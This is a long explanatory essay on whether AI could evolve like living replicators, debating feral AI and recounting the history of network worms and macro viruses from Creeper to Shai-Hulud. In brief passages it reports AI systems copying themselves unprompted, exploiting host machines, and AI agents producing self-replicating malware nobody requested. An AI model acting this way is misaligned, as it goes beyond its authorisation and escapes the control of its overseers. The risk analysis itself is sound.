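Both sides agree that unsupervised selection among AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry finds it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, through accident or malicious release, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. They disagree mainly about how close this is, and partly about how bad it would be. Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could replace or dominate humans, while Boudry expects a long arms race, noting that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

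Müller and colleagues cite reports that some AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, and that others have done so by exploiting weaknesses in the host machines. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say that the abilities allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. However, computer worms can already copy themselves. For an AI agent to evolve, its copies would also need useful inherited variation and many generations of selection.

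Müller and his colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for a great many generations, while AI systems have been domesticated from the start. Müller and his colleagues reply that they meant that the routes to a new pandemic were known in advance and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Their reply supports acting early, but it doesn't rebut Boudry's point about timing, which is that AI systems haven't been through those generations of selection.

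Rana and Singh propose a more measurable approach, which is to check an AI deployment for five properties: autonomous replication, persistent inherited information, a mechanism for variation, selection pressure, and access to an outside environment. An ordinary worm has all of these except useful variation. The Darwin Gödel Machine has variation, inheritance and selection, but its agents can't reproduce outside the researchers' procedure. On this view, the danger is that abilities that already exist separately could be combined. How close that is depends on how hard they are to combine, but it could take much less time than evolving them from scratch.

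Because nobody can say when this might happen, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle tends to ignore the harm from giving up a technology, and blames it for avoidable air pollution deaths in countries that rejected nuclear power. This objection is much stronger against sweeping restrictions on AI development than against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides support.

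## Network worms from Creeper to the Morris worm

The engineering reading and the medium reading both depend on the assumption that people wrote every self-copying program that has spread on real machines. The earliest network worms are a good test of this because there were few of them and several of their authors explained their aims. All of these programs trace back to a person. But a worm at a Xerox laboratory once malfunctioned in a way that nobody had programmed. And in 1980, messages kept multiplying, though nobody had designed them to, and disabled the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet.

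### Creeper and Reaper

Bob Thomas wrote Creeper in 1971 at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a company that helped build the ARPANET. BBN was developing a system called RSEXEC, which would let a program move to another computer, for example from a busy machine on the east coast to one on the west coast, where it was still early morning. Creeper demonstrated this ability. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) says that Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another machine with the same operating system, transfer itself there along with its files, and start running again.

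The first Creeper moved between computers without multiplying. Each move made a copy on the destination computer, but the original stopped running, so there was only ever one Creeper at a time. Its population therefore couldn't grow or include variants that competed with each other.

Ray Tomlinson, a colleague better known for inventing email, then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself instead of just moving, which probably made it the first network worm. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson couldn't recall exactly why replication had seemed interesting. He thought he had imagined a program that analysed some data, found more data elsewhere, and split off a second copy to process it. Each copy would stop when it finished. But a bug might keep a program from recognising data it had already visited, so that it kept replicating and jumping from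 site to site forever. This possibility led Tomlinson to write Reaper, which moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and shut them down.

Only about 28 ARPANET sites ran the operating system Creeper needed, and their operators had agreed to install RSEXEC. BBN ran Creeper just a few times, mostly on its own machines, and Tomlinson said it never caused unintended problems.

The columnist A. K. Dewdney later recounted a more exciting version of the story, in a passage that appears in Coding Horror's *Core War*. In this version, Creeper multiplied in a corporate laboratory until it was crowding out useful programs, and somebody wrote Reaper to get rid of it. Dewdney suspected that the story was a rumour that combined two other programs, a Bell Laboratories game called Darwin and the Xerox worm. Tomlinson's account suggests that Creeper and Reaper existed but the infestation never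 happened. Tomlinson kept none of the code, so nobody can check the details by running it. Anecdotes about runaway programs from this period are somewhat suspect unless the people involved wrote them down.

### The Xerox worms

John Shoch and Jon Hupp wrote an account of their worm experiments. They worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network. *Worms and Distributed Computations* (Cox, 2008) explains that people tended to close their programs before going home because an Alto could hold only one program in memory at a time. This left the machines idle at night, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them as if they were one big computer.

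Their worm was a single computation spread over several machines, with a *segment* running on each. To add a machine, a segment queried one Alto after another until it found an idle one. It then sent that Alto a request to restart over the network, with the segment itself as the source of the new program. The Alto fetched a copy of whatever the segment was running, ran some start-up code to establish details such as its own network number, and became a new segment. The segments regularly sent each other status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others assumed it had failed, and one of them looked for a replacement.

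The worm did not break into machines. It could not take over an Alto that was running another program, and Shoch and Hupp left out the code for writing to a local disk so that people would trust it with their machines. They used worms to display a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, run an alarm clock that telephoned people, and test network connections between as many as 120 machines.

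### The overnight accident

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines, only to exercise the mechanism that kept it at the right size. When they came back in the morning, dozens of Altos had crashed. If someone restarted one with the memory test that Altos usually ran when idle, the worm soon took over the machine and loaded its program, which immediately crashed. The worm was still short of a segment, so it kept searching for another machine.

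Some segments were evidently still running, but the building was large and nobody could tell where. Some of the machines were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and built in an emergency stop. They sent out a special packet that told every running segment to halt. All worm activity stopped, but 100 dead machines remained around the building.

They never established the cause, but they guessed that a copy of the program was corrupted while moving between machines, which kept its start-up code from running properly. This would explain why every new segment crashed, but it leaves open how a program that should crash on arrival could do so much damage.

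The most likely answer is that a segment doesn't need its start-up code once it is running. Suppose something damages that code in the memory of a working segment. The segment carries on as before, because it has already been through start-up. But it recruits machines by sending them a copy of its own program, so every machine it recruits gets the damaged start-up code and crashes. This is a bit like a healthy animal whose offspring all die at birth. It would take only one such segment, if it happened to be the one responsible for finding replacements. (Shoch and Hupp don't spell this out, and the damage could have arisen in some other way.)

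On this account, the corrupted program was an accidental variant but not a viable one, because none of its many copies made another. It could still have disabled 100 machines without exponential growth. A single segment that tried a new machine every five minutes would get through 100 in a little over eight hours.

The control rule made the effects of the accidental corruption much worse. Most replicators whose copies all fail disappear unnoticed, but Shoch and Hupp had designed this one to replace lost segments, so each failure caused another attempt.

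Worms at PARC could also grow past their limits without any damage to the program. Shoch and Hupp give the example of a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a network cable. If somebody temporarily disconnects the repeater in the middle, each segment stops receiving messages from the other and starts a replacement. This produces two worms of two segments each, so when the repeater is reconnected, the network has four segments instead of two. A link that works in only one direction can have a similar effect.

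They dealt with these problems by having segments exchange more information and shut themselves down if they kept failing to receive reports. They also wrote a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one for over a month.

### The ARPANET collapse of 1980

On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET became unusable for several hours without a worm or an attacker. Rosen (1981), in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, traced the failure to three routing messages that the network could not stop copying.

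The ARPANET relied on small computers called Interface Message Processors, or IMPs, which passed data from one to the next. To choose good routes, each IMP needed up-to-date information about the state of the others' lines. So at least once a minute, every IMP sent its neighbours a short update about its own connections. They forwarded it to their neighbours until it had reached the whole network, usually in about a tenth of a second.

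BBN's engineers used sequence numbers to stop the copying. Each IMP numbered its updates from 0 to 63, then restarted at 0. When an update arrived, the receiving IMP compared its number with that of the last update it had accepted from the same source. If the new update was later, the IMP stored it and sent it to all its neighbours. Otherwise, the IMP discarded it. An ordinary update therefore stopped circulating once every IMP had received it.

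Because the numbers start again at 0, "later" can't simply mean "larger". Update 2 is probably later than update 62. The rule was that number *n* is later than number *m* if either

- *n* is larger than *m*, by at most 32, or
- *n* is smaller than *m*, by more than 32.

The 64 numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock face. An update counts as later than the stored one if it is less than halfway round the clock ahead of it, or exactly halfway if the step doesn't pass 0. This works well for updates that are close together. The engineers expected only such updates, because an IMP could produce no more than a dozen a minute.

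During the collapse, the IMPs' memories were full of updates from a single source, IMP 50, and all of them had the number 8, 40 or 44. An IMP that received them in that order behaved as follows:

| Number stored | Number arriving | Steps ahead on the clock | What the IMP does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 32 | Accepts it and sends it to all neighbours |
| 40 | 44 | 4 | Accepts it and sends it to all neighbours |
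| 44 | 8 | 28 | Accepts it and sends it to all neighbours |

After the third step, the IMP is back where it started. Each of the three numbers is later than one of the others, so the network cannot settle on a latest update. The IMPs used most of their time and memory on these three messages and had too little left to keep their lines running.

Normally the three could never have existed together. Getting from 8 to 40 should have taken two or three minutes and used up 31 numbers in between. Rosen found the likely explanation by writing the numbers in binary:

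- 44 is 101100
- 40 is 101000
- 8 is 001000

In binary, changing a single 1 to a 0 turns 44 into 40, and changing another turns 40 into 8. The three updates were identical apart from their numbers. IMP 50 had been malfunctioning just before the collapse, and its neighbour, IMP 29, had a hardware fault that made it lose bits in this way. Rosen concluded that there had probably been only one real update, number 44, and that a faulty IMP had corrupted it twice.

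To protect against lost bits, each update carried a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that would reveal damage along the way. But when an IMP had to send an update again, it rebuilt the message from its own tables, and BBN had decided that checking those tables at every use would take too much computing time. If a bit disappeared from the table, the IMP would build a new message around the wrong number and give it a valid checksum.

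The engineers first tried restarting the IMPs in their own building. These worked until they rejoined the network, when their neighbours sent them the bad updates again. The updates had come from IMP 50, but they kept circulating even though it was off the network throughout. Restarting every IMP at the same moment would have ended the problem, but most of them were unattended and the engineers could reach them only through the network that had failed. Instead they gradually installed a patch that made the IMPs ignore anything from IMP 50. They worked out what to do in less than an hour, but doing it took several more hours.

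For the longer term, BBN changed "at most 32" to "less than 32". Under the new rule, 40 is no longer later than 8, so all the IMPs would have settled on 8 and stopped. Three numbers spaced widely around the clock, such as 0, 20 and 40, could still form a loop, but losing one bit and then another can no longer produce such a set. Rosen acknowledged that related problems might still occur.

### A spontaneous replicator or a faulty copying system?

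The three messages meet the definition of a replicator, because IMPs copied them and other IMPs copied the copies. Every ordinary update on the ARPANET also met it, though only for a tenth of a second. BBN's engineers had built a system that copied messages and relied on a numbering rule to stop the copying. The hardware fault produced a set of messages for which that rule failed, but it didn't add any new ability to copy.

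This was closer to the accidental viable variant than to the spontaneous origins in the random-byte experiments. Numbers 40 and 8 were altered copies of 44, nobody had chosen the alterations, and the altered messages went on replicating for hours. A single update would have crossed the network once and died out. With only two, the later one would have replaced the other everywhere. Replication continued because there were three, and each replaced one of the others and was replaced by the third, as in rock, paper, scissors.

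The routing updates carried only a number that caused existing software to copy them. A worm also needs a computer to copy it, but it carries instructions for making and delivering the copies.

A program can in principle gain a new instruction and do something new, but the number on an update could take only one of 64 values. None of those values would have helped the message get past the engineers' patch, which identified messages by their source, not their number. The collapse involved copying, inherited variation and even a kind of competition, but the updates had no way to adapt.

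The case still counts against a strong version of the engineering reading. People had to build the copying machinery, but they didn't have to intend sustained replication, and here they had tried hard to prevent it. The case also fits the medium reading rather well. All 64 sequence numbers were valid, so a message that lost a bit there still worked, whereas the presumed damage to the Xerox worm was in program code and made every copy fail.

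### The Christmas Tree program

In December 1987, a program that looked like a Christmas greeting spread by email through corporate and university mainframes. When a recipient ran it, it displayed a Christmas tree made of text characters while sending copies of itself to the people in the recipient's address lists. *Merry christma* (Capek, Chess and colleagues, 2003) describes the program as an early network worm that clogged networks worldwide.

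It spread only when people ran it, so some writers prefer to call it a Trojan horse, a harmful program that poses as a useful or entertaining one. But like a worm, it copied itself from machine to machine, and every replicator needs some outside help.

Cluley writes in *A short history of Christmas malware* that a German student was blamed, who claimed to have wanted only to send greetings to friends. That may well have been the motive, but it is hard to believe that the copying was accidental, because greeting your friends doesn't require a program that also writes to your friends' friends. The scale could more plausibly have been an accident, since it is easy to underestimate how fast such a program can spread. Suppose each copy goes to 50 people and one in ten of them runs it. Each round then has five times as many active copies as the last, and by the sixth round over 15,000 people are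 running it and sending nearly 800,000 messages. If only one person in 100 runs it, each round is half the size of the one before and the greeting soon dies out. The student would have had no good way of knowing in advance which would happen.

Cluley reports that the program resurfaced three years later, in 1990, and forced IBM to shut down a network of 350,000 terminals.

### The Morris worm

The Internet worm of November 1988 is now usually called the Morris worm, after its author, Robert Tappan Morris, then a first-year graduate student at Cornell. The evidence of authorship is stronger than for many later worms. Federal officials told Spafford that they had found copies of the code in Morris's account, along with records of early versions being tested on Cornell's computers. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* that a Cornell commission had concluded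 that Morris alone created the worm.

Morris refused to speak to the commission, which could only guess at his motive. The fullest account of his intentions is in the Second Circuit appeals court's decision in *United States v. Morris* (1991), where the court found that he wanted to demonstrate how poor security on computer networks was. The worm was supposed to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed.

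On each machine, the worm gathered the names of other computers from local files and network information. It then tried to break into them by exploiting flaws in two common programs, using the trust some computers gave each other's users, or guessing passwords. If it succeeded, it installed a small starter program that fetched the rest of the worm. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, estimates that it reached one in 20 internet computers or more, while an FBI article with the same title estimates that it hit about 6,000 of 60,000 within 24 hours.

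The Morris worm did its damage by installing copy after copy of itself on the same machines, which Morris had tried to avoid. It did not delete any of its victims' files.

### The one-in-seven rule

Morris knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. But an administrator could have defeated a simple check by setting up a program that always answered yes. Morris therefore had the worm ignore the answer one time in seven.

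Morris also expected people to shut their computers down every week or two, which would clear out any extra copies. If a machine that already had a copy received seven more in a week, one would stay until the next shutdown. The plan depended on how often copies arrived, which Morris badly underestimated. Spafford's chronology includes a University of Chicago machine that logged over 225 attempts, by one method alone, between midnight and 7:30 in the morning. If all of them had succeeded, the machine would have had about 32 extra copies by 7:30.

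Those extra copies would also have sent out copies of their own. Suppose every machine already has the worm, and each copy places a new one somewhere every ten minutes. One in seven stays, so each copy adds a permanent copy about every 70 minutes, and the total doubles roughly every 50 minutes. Keeping only one in 70 would have stretched the doubling time to about eight hours, which is still far too short if people restart their machines once a week. A lower ratio would only have delayed the overload, because the worm had no limit on the total number of copies.

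The code made matters worse than the rule alone would suggest. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* describes the code as programmers reconstructed it. When two copies met on a machine, they drew random numbers to decide which should quit. The loser spent some time guessing passwords and attacking other machines before it stopped. A new copy also had no record of which machines its parent had already infected, so it was liable to attack the parent's machine again. The one in seven copies that skipped the check never took part in a draw, and Seeley calls them immortal.

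Spafford found that on a heavily loaded machine, a copy of the worm could fail to contact the others and then keep running indefinitely. Orman points out that the worm therefore got worse at limiting itself as infections increased.

At the University of Utah, the Morris worm reached the computer science department's main machine at 8:49 p.m. The average number of jobs waiting to run was normally no more than 2 at that hour, but by 10:01 it was 16. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 running processes and became unusable. An administrator killed all the worms at 10:20, but by 10:41 reinfection had pushed the average to 27.

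None of this required any change to the program. The Morris worm was designed to replicate but behaved in ways its author didn't intend, and its copies inherited his mistakes. One routine seems to have been meant to send a signal to a computer at Berkeley from one copy in 15. A programming error kept it from ever sending anything, but copies of the worm still carried the routine across the country. The error didn't affect how well they spread, so there was no selection against it.

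Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause harm. The court held that they only had to prove he meant to access the computers without authorisation, and it upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

In *The Computer Jam*, a newspaper article from that November, Shoch called the Morris worm a misuse of a powerful tool. That is fair, since Shoch and Hupp had their colleagues' cooperation and Morris broke in, but good intentions had not kept the Xerox worm under control. The more important practical difference was that the Xerox worm had an emergency stop. Morris had no way to recall his worm, and when he saw what was happening he could only contact a friend at Harvard, who posted anonymous instructions for stopping it. The worm had taken down one of the gateways on the message's route,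 and the warning took almost two days to get through. Monitoring equipment was still detecting attempts to infect new machines in early December.

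## Worms since 1988 and how their authorship is known

Investigators tied the Morris worm to its author using copies of the code from his account. Few later worms have origins as well documented, and nobody has proved who wrote some of the biggest. But investigators can often tell from a worm's code whether anyone wrote it, which is much easier than finding out who did.

### Melissa and its author's confession

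Melissa appeared on 26 March 1999. It was a macro virus that also spread like a worm, because opening an infected Word document made the victim's email program send the document to the first 50 people in the address book. Police arrested David L. Smith of New Jersey six days later, after a tip from the internet provider America Online.

Smith pleaded guilty that December. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999), he admitted in two courts that he had created Melissa and built it to get past antivirus software. He had used a stolen America Online account to release it in an infected document posted to an internet newsgroup. The virus infected more than a million computers in North America.

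Smith's account of the release fits well with the source of the tip, which supports his guilty plea, though people sometimes plead guilty to things they didn't do. The federal charge was spreading a virus with intent to cause damage, so his plea also covered his intentions, which code alone can rarely establish.

### The mistakes in Slammer

The Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003 and infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found very few clues to who wrote the worm. Nobody had claimed it, the code contained no signature or comments, and nobody had found the first infected machine.

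Researchers learned much more from reverse engineering, working out from a program's machine code what it does and how. Much of Slammer's code came from a published demonstration of how to exploit the flaw it used. The worm's author added fairly simple code, including a random number generator for choosing targets, and made three small mistakes in it.

Microsoft had popularised a random number generator that multiplies the previous number by 214,013 and adds 2,531,011. Slammer adds −2,531,012 instead. Moore and colleagues think the worm's author probably meant to subtract the negative of Microsoft's number, which is the same as adding the original. To make a binary number negative, a programmer flips all its bits and then adds 1. Slammer's author seems to have forgotten to add the 1, and to have added the result instead of subtracting it.

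A programmer forgetting a step explains Slammer's constant far better than a copying error from before the outbreak does. The constant is Microsoft's number with all 32 bits flipped, and a fault that filled those bits at random would produce that value about once in 4 billion times. A single wrong instruction, on its own, could be such a copying error.

Slammer was also very short for a worm, at 376 bytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for Code Red, which spread in 2001. Like the viruses of the early 1990s, Slammer was still far too long to have arisen by chance. So it is safe to say that somebody wrote it, although the evidence gives almost no idea who.

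### Conficker's signed updates

The computer scientist Phillip Porras first caught Conficker on 20 November 2008, according to Bowden's *The last word*. Porras ran honeypots, which are unprotected computers left online to attract malware. He and two colleagues at the research institute SRI International then analyzed the worm.

*An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes how the Conficker worm received updates. Every day, each infected computer used the date to calculate the same list of 250 internet addresses, then checked them for a new program to run. The worm's creators could calculate the list too, so they only had to register one of the addresses in advance and put a program there. The system would be useless without someone to supply the updates.

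Defenders could also calculate the list, and many of them registered addresses on it to count infected machines. To stop outsiders from taking over the worm, its authors digitally signed their programs with a secret key. Every copy of Conficker carried the matching public key and discarded any program whose signature failed the check. Symantec's *The Downadup Codex* (Downadup is another name for Conficker) notes that only the worm's authors had the signing key.

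Scientific American recounts that in April 2009 Conficker finally used its update system to download a well-known program for sending spam, and that infected computers began to display fake security warnings advertising a paid cure. Somebody therefore held the key and was trying to make money with it.

Porras and his colleagues may have caught Conficker's authors testing a new version. On 27 December 2008, one of the addresses they were monitoring for the first version, Conficker A, received two requests, one of them from Kyiv, in the format of the second version, Conficker B. Copies of A couldn't produce that format. Copies of B used a different list of addresses and did not contact any of them before 1 January, so the requests must have come from a person typing them by hand or from a test program that combined both versions.

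Conficker A also avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, perhaps because its authors feared trouble with their local police. In 2009, Porras and his colleagues considered its authorship an open question and noted that some of the clues could be a deliberate diversion. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarised newer reporting by Bowden that most experts now blamed Ukrainian cybercriminals, though some still disagreed. The rival theories were that the worm was an academic exercise or a government weapon, so the dispute was only about which people had written it.

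### Shai-Hulud and the package registry

More recent worms have spread through the shared code that programmers build into their own software. JavaScript programmers get much of this code from a public registry called npm, where each package has an owner who can publish new versions. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (September 2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported that a worm called Shai-Hulud had compromised more than 500 packages.

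The worm searched a programmer's computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to a server the attacker controlled. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) explains that the worm then logged in to npm as that programmer and added malicious code to the programmer's packages. It could then spread to anyone who installed one of the new versions.

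The signs of human involvement are strong. Trend Micro, a security company, traced the attack to an email that posed as an npm security alert and tricked a developer into giving away login details. The worm also uploaded stolen passwords to public pages named Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*.

In August 2026, Australian police charged two men over their alleged part in a criminal group called TeamPCP. Cluley (2026), in *Shai-Hulud hackers*, says the group is best known for this worm. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, reports that private researchers had traced one suspect through leaked passwords and a decade-old gaming profile. The charges are unproven, and belonging to the group would not in itself show that either man wrote the 2025 original.

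When Slammer and Conficker appeared, only people could design such programs, so purpose-built parts were good evidence of a human author. Such parts are no longer enough on their own to show that a person designed a new worm, because the Claude agents in Anthropic's 2026 study produced self-replicating malware that no person had asked for. A phishing email or a server collecting stolen passwords is more useful evidence, since it suggests that somebody wanted the results, but it is not conclusive if an AI agent could have set up the server.

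### How malware families branch

Malware authors seldom start from nothing. They take code that works, change it and release the result, so malware forms families with ancestors and descendants. Conficker's early family tree is unusually well documented:

| Version | First seen | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | Spread through a single Windows flaw and avoided Ukrainian computers |
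| B | December 2008 | Also spread by guessing passwords and through USB drives, attacked antivirus software, used a longer signing key and no longer avoided Ukraine |
| B++ | February 2009 | Changed 3 of B's 297 subroutines and added about 39, which gave the authors two new ways to deliver updates |

Porras and colleagues concluded that B derived from A because the two shared much of their structure and had almost identical code for checking signatures. They added that these similarities didn't prove the same person wrote both.

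Selection certainly acted on this family. Antivirus software removed worms, and worms also competed with each other. Conficker repaired the flaw it had entered through so that other malware couldn't use it, but left a way in for its own later versions. The family therefore met Lewontin's conditions.

The variation, however, was deliberate. In February 2009, defenders announced that they had locked all the addresses that A and B would generate in future. Within days, Porras and his colleagues received B++, which could accept updates without using those addresses. They thought this might be a response to the lockout or an attempt at a more efficient system. Some 39 new subroutines arrived together in working order, whereas random errors would have produced a series of slightly altered copies, most of them broken.

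Some of the new material also came from outside the worm and the computers it infected. Conficker's authors adopted MD6, a method of computing digital fingerprints that researchers had published only months before. The security researcher Mikko Hypponen said in InternetNews' *Researchers* that he had never seen it used anywhere else. Iliopoulos and colleagues imagined malware that borrows ready-made functions from the operating system, but Conficker could not have acquired MD6 that way because Windows didn't include it.

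Later versions of Shai-Hulud show the same kind of change. By September 2026 the worm was searching 469 places for passwords and keys, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). A copying error is very unlikely to add the correct location of a file that a newly popular tool uses, though it could easily damage an existing entry in such a list. Another variant, ChainDrop, had reached more than 1,300 packages in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

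Old versions can also come back unchanged. Unlike a population of living things, a worm can recover from extinction if anyone has kept a copy. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) describes an already documented form of the Shai-Hulud worm that appeared in four package releases after a gap of 111 days. Slides from ICIR (2005), an internet research centre in Berkeley, record that Code Red 2 was largely gone by the time somebody released it again, and that there was another release in January 2004.

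Over the longer term, malware became more concentrated in a few families. Vlachos, Ilioudis and Papanikolaou (2012), in *On the Evolution of Malware Species*, analysed the WildList, a monthly record of malware that volunteers had found spreading among ordinary users. The ten largest families accounted for 38% of the entries in July 1993 and 77% in January 2010. The share of the three largest rose from 24% to 41%.

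Vlachos and colleagues describe this in Darwinian terms and say that the successful families "mutate rapidly", but they attribute it to malware writing having become a profession, in which maintaining a good program paid better than writing a new one. The figures are limited because the WildList depended on a few contributors and counted kinds of malware, not infections, and because the analysis sorted malware into families by name. They are good evidence that descendants of successful malware became more common, but they can't show whether a person or an accident produced any particular descendant.

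### Would anyone have noticed an unwritten worm?

Investigators had a reason to study all these worms closely. If a worm had arisen or improved without an author, it might be among the many samples that nobody examined as closely.

Laboratories can't study all new malware by hand. Vlachos and his colleagues cite a figure of more than 4,500 new pieces a day. At ten minutes each, they would keep over 90 analysts busy full time. Software therefore has to do much of the sorting. SRI's tool, for example, matches the subroutines of two programs and calculates how similar they are.

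Sorting samples by similarity works well for identifying families but badly for spotting accidental variants. If a copying error changed one of Conficker B's 297 subroutines, the other 296 would still match, and an analyst would naturally conclude that the sample was Conficker B. Porras and his colleagues at first dismissed even B++, with all its additions, as B in new packaging, and discovered the differences only when they compared the code in detail.

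A worm that arose from nothing, by contrast, would match no known family and would probably stand out. But analysts who found it would naturally assume that someone unknown had written it, as they did with Slammer.

Samples that don't work are even less likely to get a careful look. According to Vlachos and his colleagues, the overwhelming majority of malware consists of demonstrations and flawed attempts that never spread. A program that crashes because its author made a mistake looks much like one that crashes because of a copying error, and a security company has little reason to find out which happened. Some working samples also seem broken in testing. Conficker A, for example, would have exited without doing anything if a laboratory had tested it on a computer with a Ukrainian keyboard layout.

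Throwing away broken copies hides how often copying went wrong, which makes it hard to tell whether malware failed to adapt because errors were rare or because they were nearly always fatal. It does not hide any successful evolution, since a copy that can't replicate has no descendants.

Researchers can also detect worms without collecting samples. A *network telescope* is a large block of internet addresses that no real computers use, so hardly any legitimate traffic goes there. A worm that picks its targets at random will eventually hit it. Shannon and Moore's *Internet Worms* describes a telescope with 16 million addresses, or about 1 in 256 of the total under the older addressing system. An infected computer that tried one random address per minute would hit this telescope about every four hours, and a thousand such computers would hit it about four times a minute. Even a slow, harmless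 worm that picked targets at random would leave a trace if it lasted for weeks, though somebody would still have to pick it out from the other stray traffic.

A short outbreak is easier to miss. Moore and his colleagues thought that if Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, identifying it would have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found. Flaws in a worm can also make it harder to observe. Slammer's faulty random number generator kept many copies from ever trying the addresses the researchers were monitoring.

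Network telescopes can't detect a replicator that travels by email, in shared files or through a package registry. Detecting one depends mostly on somebody noticing a problem. Melissa overloaded mail servers, and the runaway messages of 1980 disabled the whole ARPANET. If those messages had used 1% of the network's capacity instead of nearly all of it, the engineers might have taken much longer to find them. A replicator that copied itself slowly within one company's files and did no damage could plausibly have appeared and disappeared without anyone recording it.

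It is much less likely that a worm kept adapting for years without anyone noticing. A lineage that gets better at spreading produces more copies, so it is more likely to end up in a honeypot or cause visible trouble. The main exception would be a lineage that mainly got better at hiding, a trait that antivirus software does select for.

Even if investigators caught a worm that nobody had written, they would find it hard to prove its origin. The absence of a control server or a way to make money would not be enough, because Slammer had neither. The best evidence would be a series of less capable ancestors, each only slightly different from the next. Laboratories would have been least likely to examine those ancestors, because they would have been rare, feeble or nearly identical to known malware.

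## Macro viruses that changed by accident

Accidental variants of worms would have been easy to overlook, but in the second half of the 1990s antivirus researchers could hardly avoid accidental variants of macro viruses in Microsoft Word documents. Copying errors, clean-ups and Word's file conversion kept producing altered viruses that still spread. These variants are the strongest evidence against Spafford's claim that programmers are the only source of change to viruses, though he made it in 1994, the year before the macro virus Concept appeared.

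In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, David Chess, an antivirus researcher at IBM, wrote that copying errors in a macro virus often produced a different virus that worked perfectly well. He compared machine code to an eggshell, which keeps its shape until it cracks, and macros to a lump of clay.

### Why Word macros tolerated damage

A macro is a small program that automates work in an office application. Before Word 97, people wrote Word macros in the WordBasic language, and one document could contain several. A typical macro virus ran when somebody opened an infected document. It copied its macros into the global template, a file of settings and macros that Word loads whenever it starts, and from there into other documents.

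The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev gives several reasons in *Macro Virus Identification Problems* why such a virus could survive corruption. WordBasic was an interpreted language, so a garbled line caused no trouble unless Word reached it. Word might rarely or never reach a line in the payload, the part of a virus that displays a message or does damage. Many viruses also told Word to ignore errors, so it skipped any garbled lines it did reach and continued from the next valid one.

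Copying took only about one line per macro, so only a small part of the virus had to stay intact. Virus writers often pasted the same copying code into several macros, so that the virus would spread whichever command the user chose. Bontchev suspected they did this out of laziness rather than foresight, but it gave the virus spare copies of its most important part. Chess adds that macros could contain comments, notes for human readers that don't affect the program.

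Suppose a virus has 100 lines, five consecutive lines in the middle do the copying, and an error garbles ten lines in a row. If the error is equally likely to fall anywhere and Word skips the garbled lines, the virus can still copy itself about 85% of the time. If another macro contains a spare copy of those five lines, the virus may still copy itself even when the error garbles the originals.

Bontchev defined a macro virus as a set of macros that can replicate recursively, meaning that its copies can make further copies. Any altered set that met this definition counted as a new virus, even if it was just an old virus with one macro missing. The definition is essentially a test for a viable variant, so the researchers' catalogues are unusually useful here, although many of the "new viruses" in them barely differed from the old ones.

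### Corruption

Chess reports that copying a macro could turn a few bytes, a few dozen bytes or the entire macro into garbage. This happened surprisingly often, perhaps because of a bug in the office programs. Iliopoulos and colleagues likewise blamed an error in Word.

The virus NPAD had over 70 variants, nearly all of them produced by simple corruption. Roughly half of NPAD's 100 lines were payload that rarely ran, so it could lose much of its code and still spread. Corruption generally destroyed viruses made up of a single small macro.

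Office 97 documents stored each macro as both text and compiled code. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1999) explains that the compiled code could still run when the text was missing. Some scanners examined the text and others the compiled code, so they could give different results for the same corrupted document.

A change can also be inherited and build up without making a virus better at spreading. Bontchev found that Gambler, a virus written for Word 97, gained one blank line each time it replicated. After 1,000 successive copies, it would have had about 1,000 extra blank lines and worked exactly as before. Other small changes mattered a great deal to the victim. Bontchev says that a very destructive virus, such as Wazzu, could differ by a single bit from a variant that only spread.

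### The loss of parts

One of the macros in the Johnny virus only carried a comment from the virus's author. Chess describes a user who notices some unfamiliar macros, finds the one with the comment suspicious and deletes it. The remaining macros still work, so a new variant begins to spread, though the user didn't intend to create one.

Other viruses lost macros through their own bugs. Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, calls this "devolving", and researchers marked the reduced forms by adding a digit to the name. The best-known example is Rapi. When a user saved a document with the Save command instead of Save As, a bug kept Rapi from copying some of its macros. From Bontchev's lists of the macros at each stage, it is possible to work out which events still triggered the virus:

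| Event that runs part of the virus | Rapi.A | Rapi.A1 | Rapi.A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An infected document opens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word starts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user chooses Save | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user chooses Open | Yes | Yes | No |
| The user chooses Save As | Yes | Yes | No |
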